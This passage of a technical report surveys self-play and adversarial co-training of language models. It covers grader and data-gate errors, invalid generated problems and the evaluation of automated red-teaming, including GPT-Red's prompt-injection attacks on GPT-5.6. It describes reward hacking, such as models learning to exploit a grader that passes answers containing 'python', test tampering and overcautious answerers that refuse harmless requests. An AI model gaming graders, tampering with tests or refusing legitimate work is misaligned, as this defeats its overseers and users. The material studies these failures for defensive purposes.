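In programming self-play with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this reward averaged 58.4% on programming tests and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero's reward. Each figure averages three runs. But computing the gradients took time, and after about 69 GPU-hours for each method the lead was only 1.0 percentage points on programming and 0.7 on mathematics. The 32 reference problems were from mathematics, so the reward steered the generator towards one of the two tested subjects. A single run that trained only the solver reached 48.0% on mathematics, which suggests that Absolute Zero's difficulty reward had not helped on that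 subject.

A second experiment used the theorems from SGS but gave the generator a theorem that the solver had already proved, and took the reference gradient from that proof. The generator learned to copy the theorem, since a copy has almost the same gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were nearly identical to the one it was given. The original SGS largely avoids this problem because its Conjecturer receives only unsolved theorems, and a copy of one would probably remain unsolved and earn no reward.

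Multiplying the reward by a novelty score reduced copying to less than 0.5%. The score falls as the new theorem shares more words and symbols with the old one. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than the ordinary difficulty reward, so the gradients also helped. With the combined reward, the solver needed 93 iterations to prove as many theorems as it proved in 150 with the difficulty reward. After 150 iterations the gap was small, at 2,031 theorems against 2,010, with one run of each.

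## Keeping probes valid and grades correct

An answer can fail because the answerer made a mistake, because the probe is invalid (for example, a problem with contradictory conditions or two reasonable readings), or because the grader marked a correct answer wrong. Every reward for difficulty counts all three as the answerer's mistake. The generator therefore earns the same reward for each, and training moves it towards whichever kind of failure is easiest to produce. As the answerer improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, so invalid probes and wrong grades make up a larger share of the failures the generator can find.

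### How a small error rate grows

Suppose the answerer fails on 1% of probes and the grader gives the wrong verdict 2% of the time. Among 10,000 probes there are 100 real failures, and the grader reports 98 of them. It also marks 198 of the 9,900 correct answers as wrong, so 198 of the 296 reported failures, or 67%, are false. If the answerer improves until it fails on only 0.1% of probes, 95% of reported failures are false.

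The generator can make this much worse. Suppose the grader errs only on ambiguous questions, which make up 4% of the probes, and misjudges half of them. Its average error rate is still 2%, but the generator's average reward is 0.5 for an ambiguous question and 0.01 for a clear one. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta=0.1$, the optimal generator multiplies the odds of writing an ambiguous question by $e^{4.9}$, or about 134. Ambiguous questions then rise from 4% of the probes to 85%, the same grader is wrong 42% of the time, and almost 99% of the reported faults are false.

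A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a fault in the original sample counts only when two graders both report it. If each errs independently on 2% of all probes, the share of counted faults that are false falls from 67% to 4%. If both misjudge half of the ambiguous questions, it falls only to about 50%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites evidence that nine leading language models used as judges provide only about two independent votes.

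### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random grading errors do little harm when the tasks are fixed. Let $J$ be the probability that the grader passes a correct answer minus the probability that it passes a wrong one. As long as $J$ is positive, correct answers receive more reward on average than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of GRPO, accuracy keeps rising when $J$ is positive, stalls when $J=0$, and falls when $J$ is negative. In programming experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best test score during a run was 0.892 with 5% errors in each direction and 0.869 with 30%.

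Grading errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

In co-training, grading errors help the answerer when wrong answers pass and the generator when correct answers fail. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based mathematics checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, so their errors mostly help the generator. Language-model judges' errors can help either model. In one test on competition problems, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

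### Seven runs with and without a data gate

*Survive or Collapse* tests how much it matters to have a data gate that keeps invalid probes out of training. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, is both the generator and the solver. In the first task, the generator writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. The second task has the same form but uses a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every accepted program returns one whole number.

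With the gate on, a Python program enters the training pool only if it runs successfully and prints the same output on two runs. With the gate off, every response in a readable format enters. The solver's reward depends either on the program's true output or on agreement among the solver's 16 attempts. The generator's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the generator claimed.

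| Gate | Generator's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
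| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, the accuracies were about 0.14 and 0.53. Every Python run with the gate improved greatly, even when the solver's reward never used a true answer, while all those without the gate collapsed.

The solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed because their attempts could agree without being right. If $k$ of the 16 attempts give the same answer, each of them earns $k/16$. If ten attempts answer "0" and the other six all differ, each "0" earns 0.63 and each of the others earns 0.06, regardless of what the program prints. Training therefore makes "0" more common. Once all 16 attempts agree, they all earn 1, so every advantage is zero and the reward no longer changes the solver. *Survive or Collapse* calls this a self-consistent attractor. In the ungated Python runs, the agreement reward exceeded true accuracy by almost 1 within about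 200 steps, which means the solver's attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong.

The solvers rewarded for true outputs failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the generator wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how decimals were displayed. No answer to such a program is reliably correct, so the solver learned nothing useful from the reward.

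The small language cannot produce such programs, and there the solvers rewarded for true outputs did not collapse. One of them scored 0.58 without a gate, hardly different from a gated run's 0.60 given that each score comes from only 150 questions. This limits the paper's claim that no reward is sufficient without a gate, since a reward based on true outputs prevented collapse where every task had a definite answer. The experiments also covered only four combinations of rewards, none of which penalised the generator for invalid tasks.

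### The paradox of the grounded proposer

In Python without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the generator's reward used true outputs than when it used the generator's own claims. *Survive or Collapse* calls this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. It attributes the faster collapse to the generator writing cleaner programs when it has access to the truth, which can make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree.

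The evidence for this is weak. The explanation conflicts with the paper's own statement that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, and in the small language, the run with the better-informed generator finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. It is safer to conclude that giving the generator accurate information does not protect a solver whose own reward does not depend on the truth.

### A leaking gate

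A further experiment let a fraction of the failing Python programs through. The solver was rewarded for agreement, and the generator's reward used its own claims. With a 5% leak, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but it was 0.004 with a 40% leak.

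The leak rate is the share of invalid programs that are admitted to the training pool. The share of the pool that is invalid also depends on how many of the proposed programs are invalid. If 80 of every 100 proposed programs were invalid, a 5% leak would admit four of them alongside the 20 valid ones, so about 17% of the pool would be invalid. A 40% leak would admit 32, raising that share to about 62%.

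A broader test, which averaged several kinds of task, took longer to show the damage. At a 40% leak, its score was still 0.329, slightly above the starting value of 0.313.

*Survive or Collapse* contrasts this with the theory for fixed tasks. If $J$ describes the gate, it equals one minus the leak rate and stays positive until the gate admits every invalid task, yet training collapsed much earlier. The paper attributes this to invalid tasks also changing what the generator writes next, which amplifies the noise. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because $J$ in the theory describes how a grader judges answers, not how a gate sorts tasks.

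Opening the gate later did not help either. A run that switched to a 5% leak after 150 strict steps fell to 0.420 by step 450, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. But the run that leaked 5% from the start averaged 0.668 late in training, so some of that drop may be chance.

Even with a strict gate, the supply of new tasks can dwindle. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the generator's proposals entered the pool. The solver kept improving for a while on stored tasks and then stopped. *Survive or Collapse* recommends adding outside tasks at that point instead of relaxing the gate.

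### Invalid questions in R-Zero

R-Zero, the challenger-solver system for mathematics, does not check whether its questions make sense. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, had GPT-5.6-Sol judge 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% to 39.5%.

R-Zero's filter made this worse. To select questions of medium difficulty, it keeps those on which the solver's answers partly agree. This removes many clear questions that the solver can handle, because its answers to them are nearly unanimous, and keeps ambiguous questions, which split its answers. In the fifth round, only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter were valid. These percentages imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

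Dineen and colleagues found a similar decline by a different measure. They had GPT-4.1-mini independently solve problems from an 8B challenger and compare its answers with the challenger's. The challenger's answer was correct for 81.4% of problems in the first iteration, 45.5% in the second and 38.0% in the fifth. Harder problems could explain part of the fall. Their vocabulary restriction, which made the problems more varied, lowered the share of correct answers by about seven percentage points.

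*Questioning the Questions* tests whether invalid questions harm the solver by comparing two training sets of 1,273 questions. Both contain the same 766 valid questions, but one adds 507 invalid questions and the other adds repaired versions of them. The starting model averaged 46.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 46.5% after training on the unrepaired set and 49.9% after training on the repaired set. GPT-5.6-Sol made the repairs, so the repaired questions may also have been better in other ways, but the solver lost most of the benefit of training when the invalid questions were left in.

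### Teaching the solver to reject questions

The same team's remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver on 1,943 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol has labelled as valid or invalid. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer to a valid question or for rejecting an invalid one, loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid one, and otherwise earns 0. (A response without a final answer loses 0.1.) Suppose the solver judges a question to be invalid with probability $q$, and would solve it with probability $p$ if it were valid. Rejecting the question pays better than answering when

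$$q-0.5(1-q)\;>\;(1-q)\,p.$$

This requires $q$ above 0.6 for an easy question with $p=1$, but only above one third for a valid-looking question that the solver cannot answer. The reward therefore makes the solver quicker to reject hard questions.

During co-training, the solver checks each new question nine times. If it rejects the question in more than half of these checks, the generator receives a negative reward and the question is not used for training. Otherwise, the generator earns a reward for medium difficulty if the question passes a novelty check. Labelled questions from the first stage make up 10% of the solver's later training data, so that it can still recognise invalid questions.

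With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero's mathematics average peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 34.6% by the tenth, well below the untrained model. R-Quest reached 51.9% in the tenth round, and from the fourth round on, 94.5% to 97.5% of its questions were valid. Removing the validity check led to a late collapse, while removing the novelty check caused only a mild decline.

The last figure may be flattering because the same model, GPT-5.6-Sol, labelled the training questions and judged the results. The benchmark scores do not have this problem. The solver also became strict. On held-out questions from R-Zero, the final version rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but the reported scores imply that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. Even on valid questions, the majority answer that R-Quest used as its answer key was correct only 55% of the time in the last round, compared with 2%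 for R-Zero.

### Checking validity before difficulty

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, require the generator to supply an answer with each problem. A separate checker examines the pair, and the generator earns

$$R=\mathbf 1[\text{the pair is valid}]\,(1-\text{solve rate}).$$

An invalid problem earns no reward, however often the solver fails on it. A valid problem that the solver never solves earns the full reward, whereas Absolute Zero's rule gives it nothing. The solver still trains mainly on problems it sometimes gets right. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) puts a similar filter on its generator's reward, because rewarding medium difficulty alone often led to unsolvable tasks.

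For integrals, the check is nearly exact, because a program can differentiate the proposed answer and compare the result with the problem. In the first 50 training steps, the share of valid problems rose from 30.6% to 65.2% and the problems became slightly easier. They became harder only after that, and the solve rate on valid problems fell from 42.0% to 17.6% by step 200. After three rounds, the solver's accuracy on competition integrals had risen from 28.8% to 51.0%, compared with final accuracies of 30.5% for R-Zero and 38.8% for ordinary GRPO without generated problems.

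Lai and colleagues used language models as checkers for general mathematics. After one round, their method beat ordinary GRPO by only 1.4 percentage points on these problems, compared with 4.3 on integrals. The tasks differ in other ways, so the checker may not explain the whole gap. The checkers, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, were both much stronger than the four-billion-parameter solver. Developers overseeing a frontier model may have no stronger model to use as a checker.

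### Training the grader as well

A fixed grader keeps making the same errors, which the other two models can exploit, so some developers train the grader too. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn. The evaluator sorts each reply into one of three classes, and the defender receives a reward of −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for safe, helpful guidance.

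Tan and colleagues collect the attacks and replies from training, have several outside models vote on the correct class, and train the evaluator to match the vote. If the evaluator were rewarded for agreeing with the defender instead, all three models could settle on the same mistake. Their method keeps adding labels for the newest attacks, but the grades can be only as good as the outside models' votes.

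The evaluator's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% for the 4B model, from 54.9% to 64.3% for the 8B model and from 97.0% to 98.2% for the 14B model. The two smaller evaluators were still wrong more than a third of the time. The 14B result may be too favourable, because the test included only replies that two labelling methods agreed on, which would leave out many borderline cases.

The success rate of attacks on the 14B defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailBreakBench. But the ablations don't include a run with a frozen evaluator, so it's unclear whether training the evaluator helped. Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify evaluation errors over successive rounds.

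### Anchoring with a little human data

Human examples can keep the generator from drifting even if nobody checks its individual probes. Yu and colleagues' R-Few, a version of R-Zero that shows the challenger human-written questions, doesn't need many of them. With about 2,300 questions instead of 11,600, the 8B model averaged 55.1% and kept almost half of its gain over R-Zero.

The examples also prevented a form of reward hacking. R-Zero's questions became much longer during training, which made them harder and raised their variety score, based on word pairs, without requiring deeper reasoning. R-Few's questions stayed about the same length.

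Anchoring does not make individual questions valid, though. R-Few still uses the solver's majority answer as the answer key for generated questions, so a mistake can earn a reward if most of the solver's answers share it. Yu and colleagues leave open-ended subjects, which have no objective test of correctness, to future work.

A flawed anchor can still be useful. Damani and colleagues trained their discriminator for the arithmetic task on demonstrations written by another model, o4-mini. About 10% of these involved tampering with the tests, but the answerer almost never tampered after training. The researchers expect this pressure against cheating only when the demonstrations contain the desired behaviour.

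### When no program can check the answer

Oversight usually has no program to run and no answer key, so the generator and answerer may come to share the same errors. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Dr. Zero, where the generator writes a question and answer from a document and the solver has to find the answer by searching. The generator's reward is highest when exactly one of five attempts matches its answer, and zero when none does.

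A question with a wrong reference answer can earn reward if the solver has already trained on the same mistake from the same document. Some of the solver's attempts will then match the wrong answer, making the question look hard but solvable. Otherwise, the solver should not reproduce the mistake, and the question should earn nothing. An audit by a stronger model found that the share of attempts that agreed with a wrong answer rose from under 0.5% in the first round to 6.1% for a 4B model and 8.8% for a 9B model in the third.

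Checking each answer with six more samples from the same model reduced these shares only slightly, to 5.7% and 7.2%. CrossFit, a more effective method, splits the documents into two halves, trains an extra solver on each, and has each solver score the questions from the other half. This reduced false agreement to 3.0% and 3.7%. It also raised the main solver's average on seven search benchmarks from 40.0% to 48.8% at 4B and from 42.8% to 51.2% at 9B. Splitting individual questions at random worked much less well because questions from one document could land in both halves. Training the solvers separately can't remove errors that both learned before co-training began.

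Developers can also have people check a sample of the reported faults. In the example with a 2% grader error rate, checking 100 reported faults would estimate the false share to within about ten percentage points, enough to notice a rise from 67% to 99%. The sample has to come from the generator's current probes, because a grader's accuracy on one set of cases may not hold on another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

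Faults the grader misses are much harder to find this way. In the same example, only two of the 9,704 answers the grader accepts are wrong, so people would have to check an average of nearly 5,000 accepted answers for each fault they find.

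## Reading a run and judging the result

The success rate of probes is the easiest number to follow during co-training, but a fall from, say, 40% to 10% has several possible causes. The answerer may have improved, it may have started refusing everything, or the generator may have collapsed onto a few probes that the answerer has learned to handle.

Invalid probes can have the same effect if the rate counts them as failed attacks. Suppose half of valid probes succeed throughout training, but the share of valid probes drops from 80% to 20%. The overall rate then falls from 40% to 10% although the answerer hasn't changed. If the grader mistakes invalid probes for valid ones, the rate rises instead. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender had instructions never to output Unicode symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader would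 count as a violation. They describe such ambiguous requests as a common attacker trick.

| Possible cause of the fall | Measurement | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The answerer improved | Newly trained generators against early and late answerers | They succeed less often against the late one, which still helps with harmless requests |
| The answerer learned only this generator's habits | A newly trained generator against the latest answerer | It succeeds much more often than the current generator |
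| The generator collapsed | Older generators against the latest answerer, and a count of distinct kinds of probe | Older generators do better than the current one, and the count has fallen |
| Probes became invalid | A human check of recent probes | Fewer are valid, and the success rate among valid ones has not fallen |
| The answerer refuses everything | Harmless requests | Compliance has fallen sharply |

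Several of these causes can occur in the same run, so a positive result for one doesn't rule out the others. It is best to check validity first because every other measurement relies on the grader.

### Cross-play between saved versions

In cross-play, developers test each saved generator against each saved answerer. The two tables below are invented. They give the percentage of probes that succeed for models saved at three points in training. In the first run, both models make progress:

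| | Answerer 1 | Answerer 2 | Answerer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 40 | 18 | 6 |
| Generator 2 | 52 | 30 | 11 |
| Generator 3 | 61 | 44 | 20 |

In the second, they cycle:

| | Answerer 1 | Answerer 2 | Answerer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 40 | 10 | 55 |
| Generator 2 | 12 | 30 | 5 |
| Generator 3 | 35 | 14 | 20 |

Both runs have the same training curve (40%, 30%, 20%), because training only pairs models from the same point in time. In the first run, each generator does worse against later answerers, and each answerer does worse against later generators. In the second, Answerer 2 resists Generator 1, but Answerer 3 has lost that resistance. Generator 1 succeeds 55% of the time against Answerer 3, nearly three times the final 20% on the training curve.

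If only the generator had got worse, the numbers would fall from top to bottom in every column. An answerer that refuses everything would have a column of zeros, which looks like perfect progress. Cross-play also misses any weakness that none of the saved generators can exploit, as the KataGo experiments showed.

The amount of grading depends on how many versions developers compare. With 200 probes per pairing, the nine pairings above need 1,800 graded answers, and ten versions of each model would need 20,000. At 200 probes, a measured rate of 20% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a five-point gap between two pairings could easily be chance. If the generator has to read an answer before attacking it, as a biography critic does, it must also write new probes for every pairing.

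### A new generator against a frozen answerer

A more demanding test is to freeze the answerer and train a new generator to break it. Let $S(\pi,\rho)$ be the success rate of generator $\rho$ against answerer $\pi$. The answerer's worst case is

$$S^*(\pi)=\max_\rho S(\pi,\rho).$$

In game theory, exploitability is a measure of how a strategy performs against its worst-case opponent. Computing it exactly requires searching every possible course of the game, which is infeasible in large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained an opponent with search and reinforcement learning and measured how well it did. Their estimate converged to the exact value in small games, and the opponent learned to exploit even an agent based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in large ones.

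A trained generator $\hat\rho$ can't do better than the best possible one, so $S(\pi,\hat\rho)\le S^*(\pi)$. A high success rate therefore proves that the answerer is weak, but a low one may only mean that the generator is weak. If 300 probes from a new generator all fail, developers can be 95% confident that this generator succeeds less than about 1% of the time, but a generator that training failed to find could still succeed more often.

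Running the same test on earlier versions of the answerer makes a low result more convincing. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. New opponents won about 1.0 units per round when trained against an early version of Solly, but only about 0.25 when trained against later versions. Their success against the early version shows that the method used to train them could find weaknesses, so their lower winnings later probably reflect a real improvement in Solly. The opponents could use a small network because a frozen agent doesn't change in response to them.

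*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trains two new opponents against its agent for the board game Diplomacy. One is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and treats the agent as a black box. The other starts from the agent's own networks and learns to exploit them. Language-model developers face a similar choice of starting point for a new generator. A generator that starts from the co-trained one can already attack but may share its blind spots. One that starts from an ordinary language model is more independent but may never succeed often enough to learn.

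Testing a copy of the answerer that needs less compute can be misleading. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) found that training an opponent against SearchBot, an agent that searches before each move, would take too much compute. An attacker trained instead against a network that imitates SearchBot scored at least 42%, where seven equal players would average about 14%. The paper treats that score as a likely upper limit on how well a similar attacker would do against SearchBot itself. The copy's weaknesses may come from its lack of search.

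The strength of the new opponent can also change which agent looks safest. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), two agents trained by reinforcement learning looked less exploitable than one trained to imitate human play when the researchers tested them with a simple kind of exploiter. The comparison was less clear when they used the best exploiter they found for each agent. The researchers also warn that agents can be hard to exploit without playing well, for example if they all follow prearranged moves and unite against anyone who deviates. Similarly, an answerer that refuses everything can be hard to exploit without answering well.

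The result depends on how long the attacker trains, so it helps to report that too. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, measured robustness by how many training steps an attacker needed before it could exploit the victim. If a new generator takes 50 steps to reach a 20% success rate against one answerer and 500 against another, the second is harder to break, even though both eventually fail. This test requires a full training run for each answerer, so developers will probably reserve it for a few important versions.

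### Held-out probes, harmless requests and people

Held-out probes take less work because developers can reuse them, but splitting them at random makes the test too easy. If a generator writes 50 versions of one trick and 25 of them go into the test set, the answerer can pass by recognising the trick. Developers have to hold out a whole family of probes, such as every attack that uses a particular strategy or every task in one domain.

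Developers can find such families by plotting the probes' embeddings, which can also reveal a collapse during training. Liu and colleagues plotted attacks based on 1,000 different starting requests. Those from the attacker trained alone were scattered at first but later formed a few clusters.

Tests with harmless requests are the main safeguard against useless refusal, and they need enough prompts to detect a small change. At 90% compliance, a set of 250 prompts has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. La Malfa and colleagues report two compliance rates for their 7B adapter defender on harmless XSTest prompts, 88.4% in one table and 91.5% in another. The original model complied with 91.2%, so training lowered compliance by 2.8 points according to the first table and raised it by 0.3 points according to the second.

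Their timings also show that testing takes a noticeable share of the compute. Running all nine test suites on one GPU took about as long as training a small adapter on three GPUs.

People can try ideas that no saved model has learned. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that human players could beat trained agents in the fighting game Street Fighter fairly consistently with simple strategies, such as defending and then using a well-timed low kick, even though the agents defended themselves when attacked.

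In a fixed set of scenarios, however, an automated attacker can succeed far more often than people. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. They caution that people may still find new kinds of scenario or attack that GPT-Red doesn't cover. Human testers are therefore most useful for exploring beyond the training scenarios, since a model can already generate many variations within them.

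### A run in which the prover hardly moved

A failed run can be as hard to interpret as a successful one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits its argument into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability. They concluded that the theory's incentives don't reliably produce an equilibrium that models can learn.

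Their debates concern multiple-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The prover and estimator start from the same model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and have separate weights. Each of up to 100 iterations works as follows:

1. The prover and estimator debate each sampled claim three times.
2. An oracle, played by GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judges the subclaims by majority vote.
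3. The estimator trains to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the oracle's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false).
4. Every fifth iteration, the prover trains with GRPO and a KL penalty.

The prover learns more slowly, as the theory requires. But the estimator's loss is no longer the prover's gain, so this isn't the zero-sum game in the theorem.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model barely changed. With larger models of 3B and 8B parameters, the estimators were still erratic and the provers' rewards stayed near zero. The 8B run took four days for 120 iterations.

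A prover reward near zero would not be a bad sign on its own, because a good estimator should leave the prover little to gain, but the estimator's results rule out that explanation. An accuracy of 0.6 may be no better than always answering "true", if 60% of the subclaims are true. In the example transcript, the estimator's probabilities were all close to 0.5, and always giving 0.5 would earn a Brier score of 0.25 without any knowledge of the passage.

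The flat KL divergence is more informative, since it means training barely changed the prover. Guan and Hou acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have given similar results. That conflicts with their abstract, where they say that agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator or collapsed into uninformative equilibria. A prover that hardly changes can't converge to a new strategy. The run also gives little evidence about cycling, which requires both models to change.

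The lack of movement could have a simpler explanation. The prover is updated once every five iterations, so 100 iterations allow only 20 updates, whereas the rewards in Bullwinkel and colleagues' red-teaming system took about 500 steps to level off. Three debates per claim also give GRPO little to compare, especially if all three earn the same reward.

Guan and Hou nevertheless call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". But they also list limitations that they say probably contributed to the lack of learning, including small models, limited computing power, shallow debates and no direct supervision of how the prover splits its claims. They also found that subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and that rewards were only weakly related to correctness.

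The estimator's failure is especially hard to attribute to the game. It trained by ordinary supervised learning against a nearly stationary prover, so it should have improved if the labels were reliable and the task was within its ability. If the estimator and prover each learned well against a frozen partner but failed when trained together, that would be evidence of a structural mismatch. Guan and Hou did not observe this pattern.

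Their plan for future work would test this more fairly. In order, the steps are:

1. Make the oracle reliable, using claims that a program can check, and measure how much the rewards vary.
2. Freeze the model and collect subclaims by prompting alone. Measure whether they support the original claim, and keep a clean set.
3. Train the estimator on that set until it gives accurate probabilities for new subclaims.
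4. Keep the estimator frozen and restrict the prover to a few types of subclaim, to see whether more structure makes learning easier.
5. Resume joint training with many estimator steps per prover step, a slower prover and a stronger KL penalty.
6. Test obfuscated arguments only when training is stable.

The order matters because slowing the prover and strengthening the penalty would make this prover change even less. Those steps can help only after the earlier ones have given it a useful reward. Testing obfuscation comes last for a similar reason, since developers can learn little about deliberately misleading arguments from a prover that can't produce coherent ones.

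### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6, the OpenAI model trained on attacks from GPT-Red, is a case where training clearly changed the defender. The evaluation used several kinds of held-out attack:

- Stronger attacks: Wallace and colleagues tried each attack several times against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and tested it on the more successful half.
- New datasets: they held out one dataset from each broad domain, such as web search.
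- A new domain: they held out all tasks in which an agent writes and edits software.

During training, the defender's average success rate rose above 50% on all of these sets and reached 89% on the best one. The tests are demanding because the model had seen none of the attacks, but a score just above 50% still means that the defender failed on nearly half of the attempts. Wallace and colleagues note that errors and ambiguity in the grading sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

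If each attack had only a few trials, chance could explain some of the gap between the stronger and weaker halves. Suppose every attack has a 50% chance of success and gets four trials. Ranking the attacks by their results would still produce a "stronger" half with an average success rate of 69% and a "weaker" half with 31%. More trials would reduce the gap due to chance, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

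In a separate exercise, GPT-Red could query each defender repeatedly and refine its attacks. Its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's document describing the model's safety tests, this kind of score is the number of successful attempts divided by all queries to the defender, so it isn't the share of scenarios that GPT-Red eventually broke. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 56% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and successes may be concentrated in a few weak scenarios, so the share of scenarios broken could be much lower. The exercise also left out the additional protections around the deployed model, which makes attacks look more successful than they would be in practice.

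The Decoder reports Anthropic's results on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, where the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts. That figure can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6's, which is an average per attempt.

GPT-Red wrote the training attacks and much of the test. Holding out its strongest attacks can show whether GPT-5.6 memorised particular examples, and testing in a new domain can show whether GPT-5.6's defence carries over to other tasks. Neither test can reveal an attack strategy that GPT-Red never learned to use. GPT-Red had also finished training before it attacked GPT-5.6, so it could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6, but its weights were not updated in response. The evaluation still needs a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6, preferably from a different starting model.

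Other attacks provide some independent evidence. After a human check corrected one grading error, GPT-5.6 was found to have resisted every attack in a set that people wrote for a 2025 competition. But they wrote the attacks for other models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. In the system card's tests of known attacks on search and function-calling tools, GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the model, scored 0.910 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.697. GPT-Red is probably not the only difference between those two models.

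The system card also suggests that the improvement does not extend to jailbreaks, which are attempts to draw out forbidden replies. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on them as GPT-5.5. These attacks could span several messages, and Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had less training on both jailbreaks and longer conversations.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether the security gains came from the model losing capability or refusing more requests. In the announcement of GPT-Red, they report that general capabilities were unaffected and that targeted tests did not suggest the model was refusing legitimate requests by default, but they give no refusal rates. TechRepublic points out that the security results come from OpenAI's own evaluation and still need independent testing.

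### When to stop, roll back or change the generator

A run can stop when new generators, each trained with the same budget, succeed equally often against successive versions of the answerer. Scores on held-out families should also have levelled off, and compliance with harmless requests should be close to where it started. A flat training curve alone is not enough. If new generators still succeed too often once progress has stopped, more of the same training is unlikely to help.

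Rolling back makes sense when the latest answerer has lost something that an earlier one had. One sign is a fall in compliance larger than the test's sampling error. Another is an old generator that starts succeeding again, as Generator 1 does in the invented example. Frequent checkpoints limit how much training is lost when a run collapses suddenly, as one of the adapter runs did. Developers need to address the likely cause before restarting, for instance by replaying more old probes or raising the share of harmless requests, because otherwise the run may fail in the same way.

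The generator needs changing when it no longer finds faults that the answerer still has. Typical signs are that a new generator does much better, or that the current one writes fewer kinds of probe. If the current generator's KL divergence is flat and its reward isn't improving, it may need a head start, easier targets or a less noisy reward. If many of its probes are invalid, developers should repair the data gate or grader first, because a stronger generator would only exploit the same errors faster.

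Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured failure rate also tends to make that rate an underestimate. Suppose 20 checkpoints of the answerer all have a true failure rate of 20%, and developers test each on a separate sample of 200 probes. The best-looking checkpoint would appear to fail on only about 15%. To get an unbiased estimate of its failure rate, developers need to test it again on probes that played no part in the choice.
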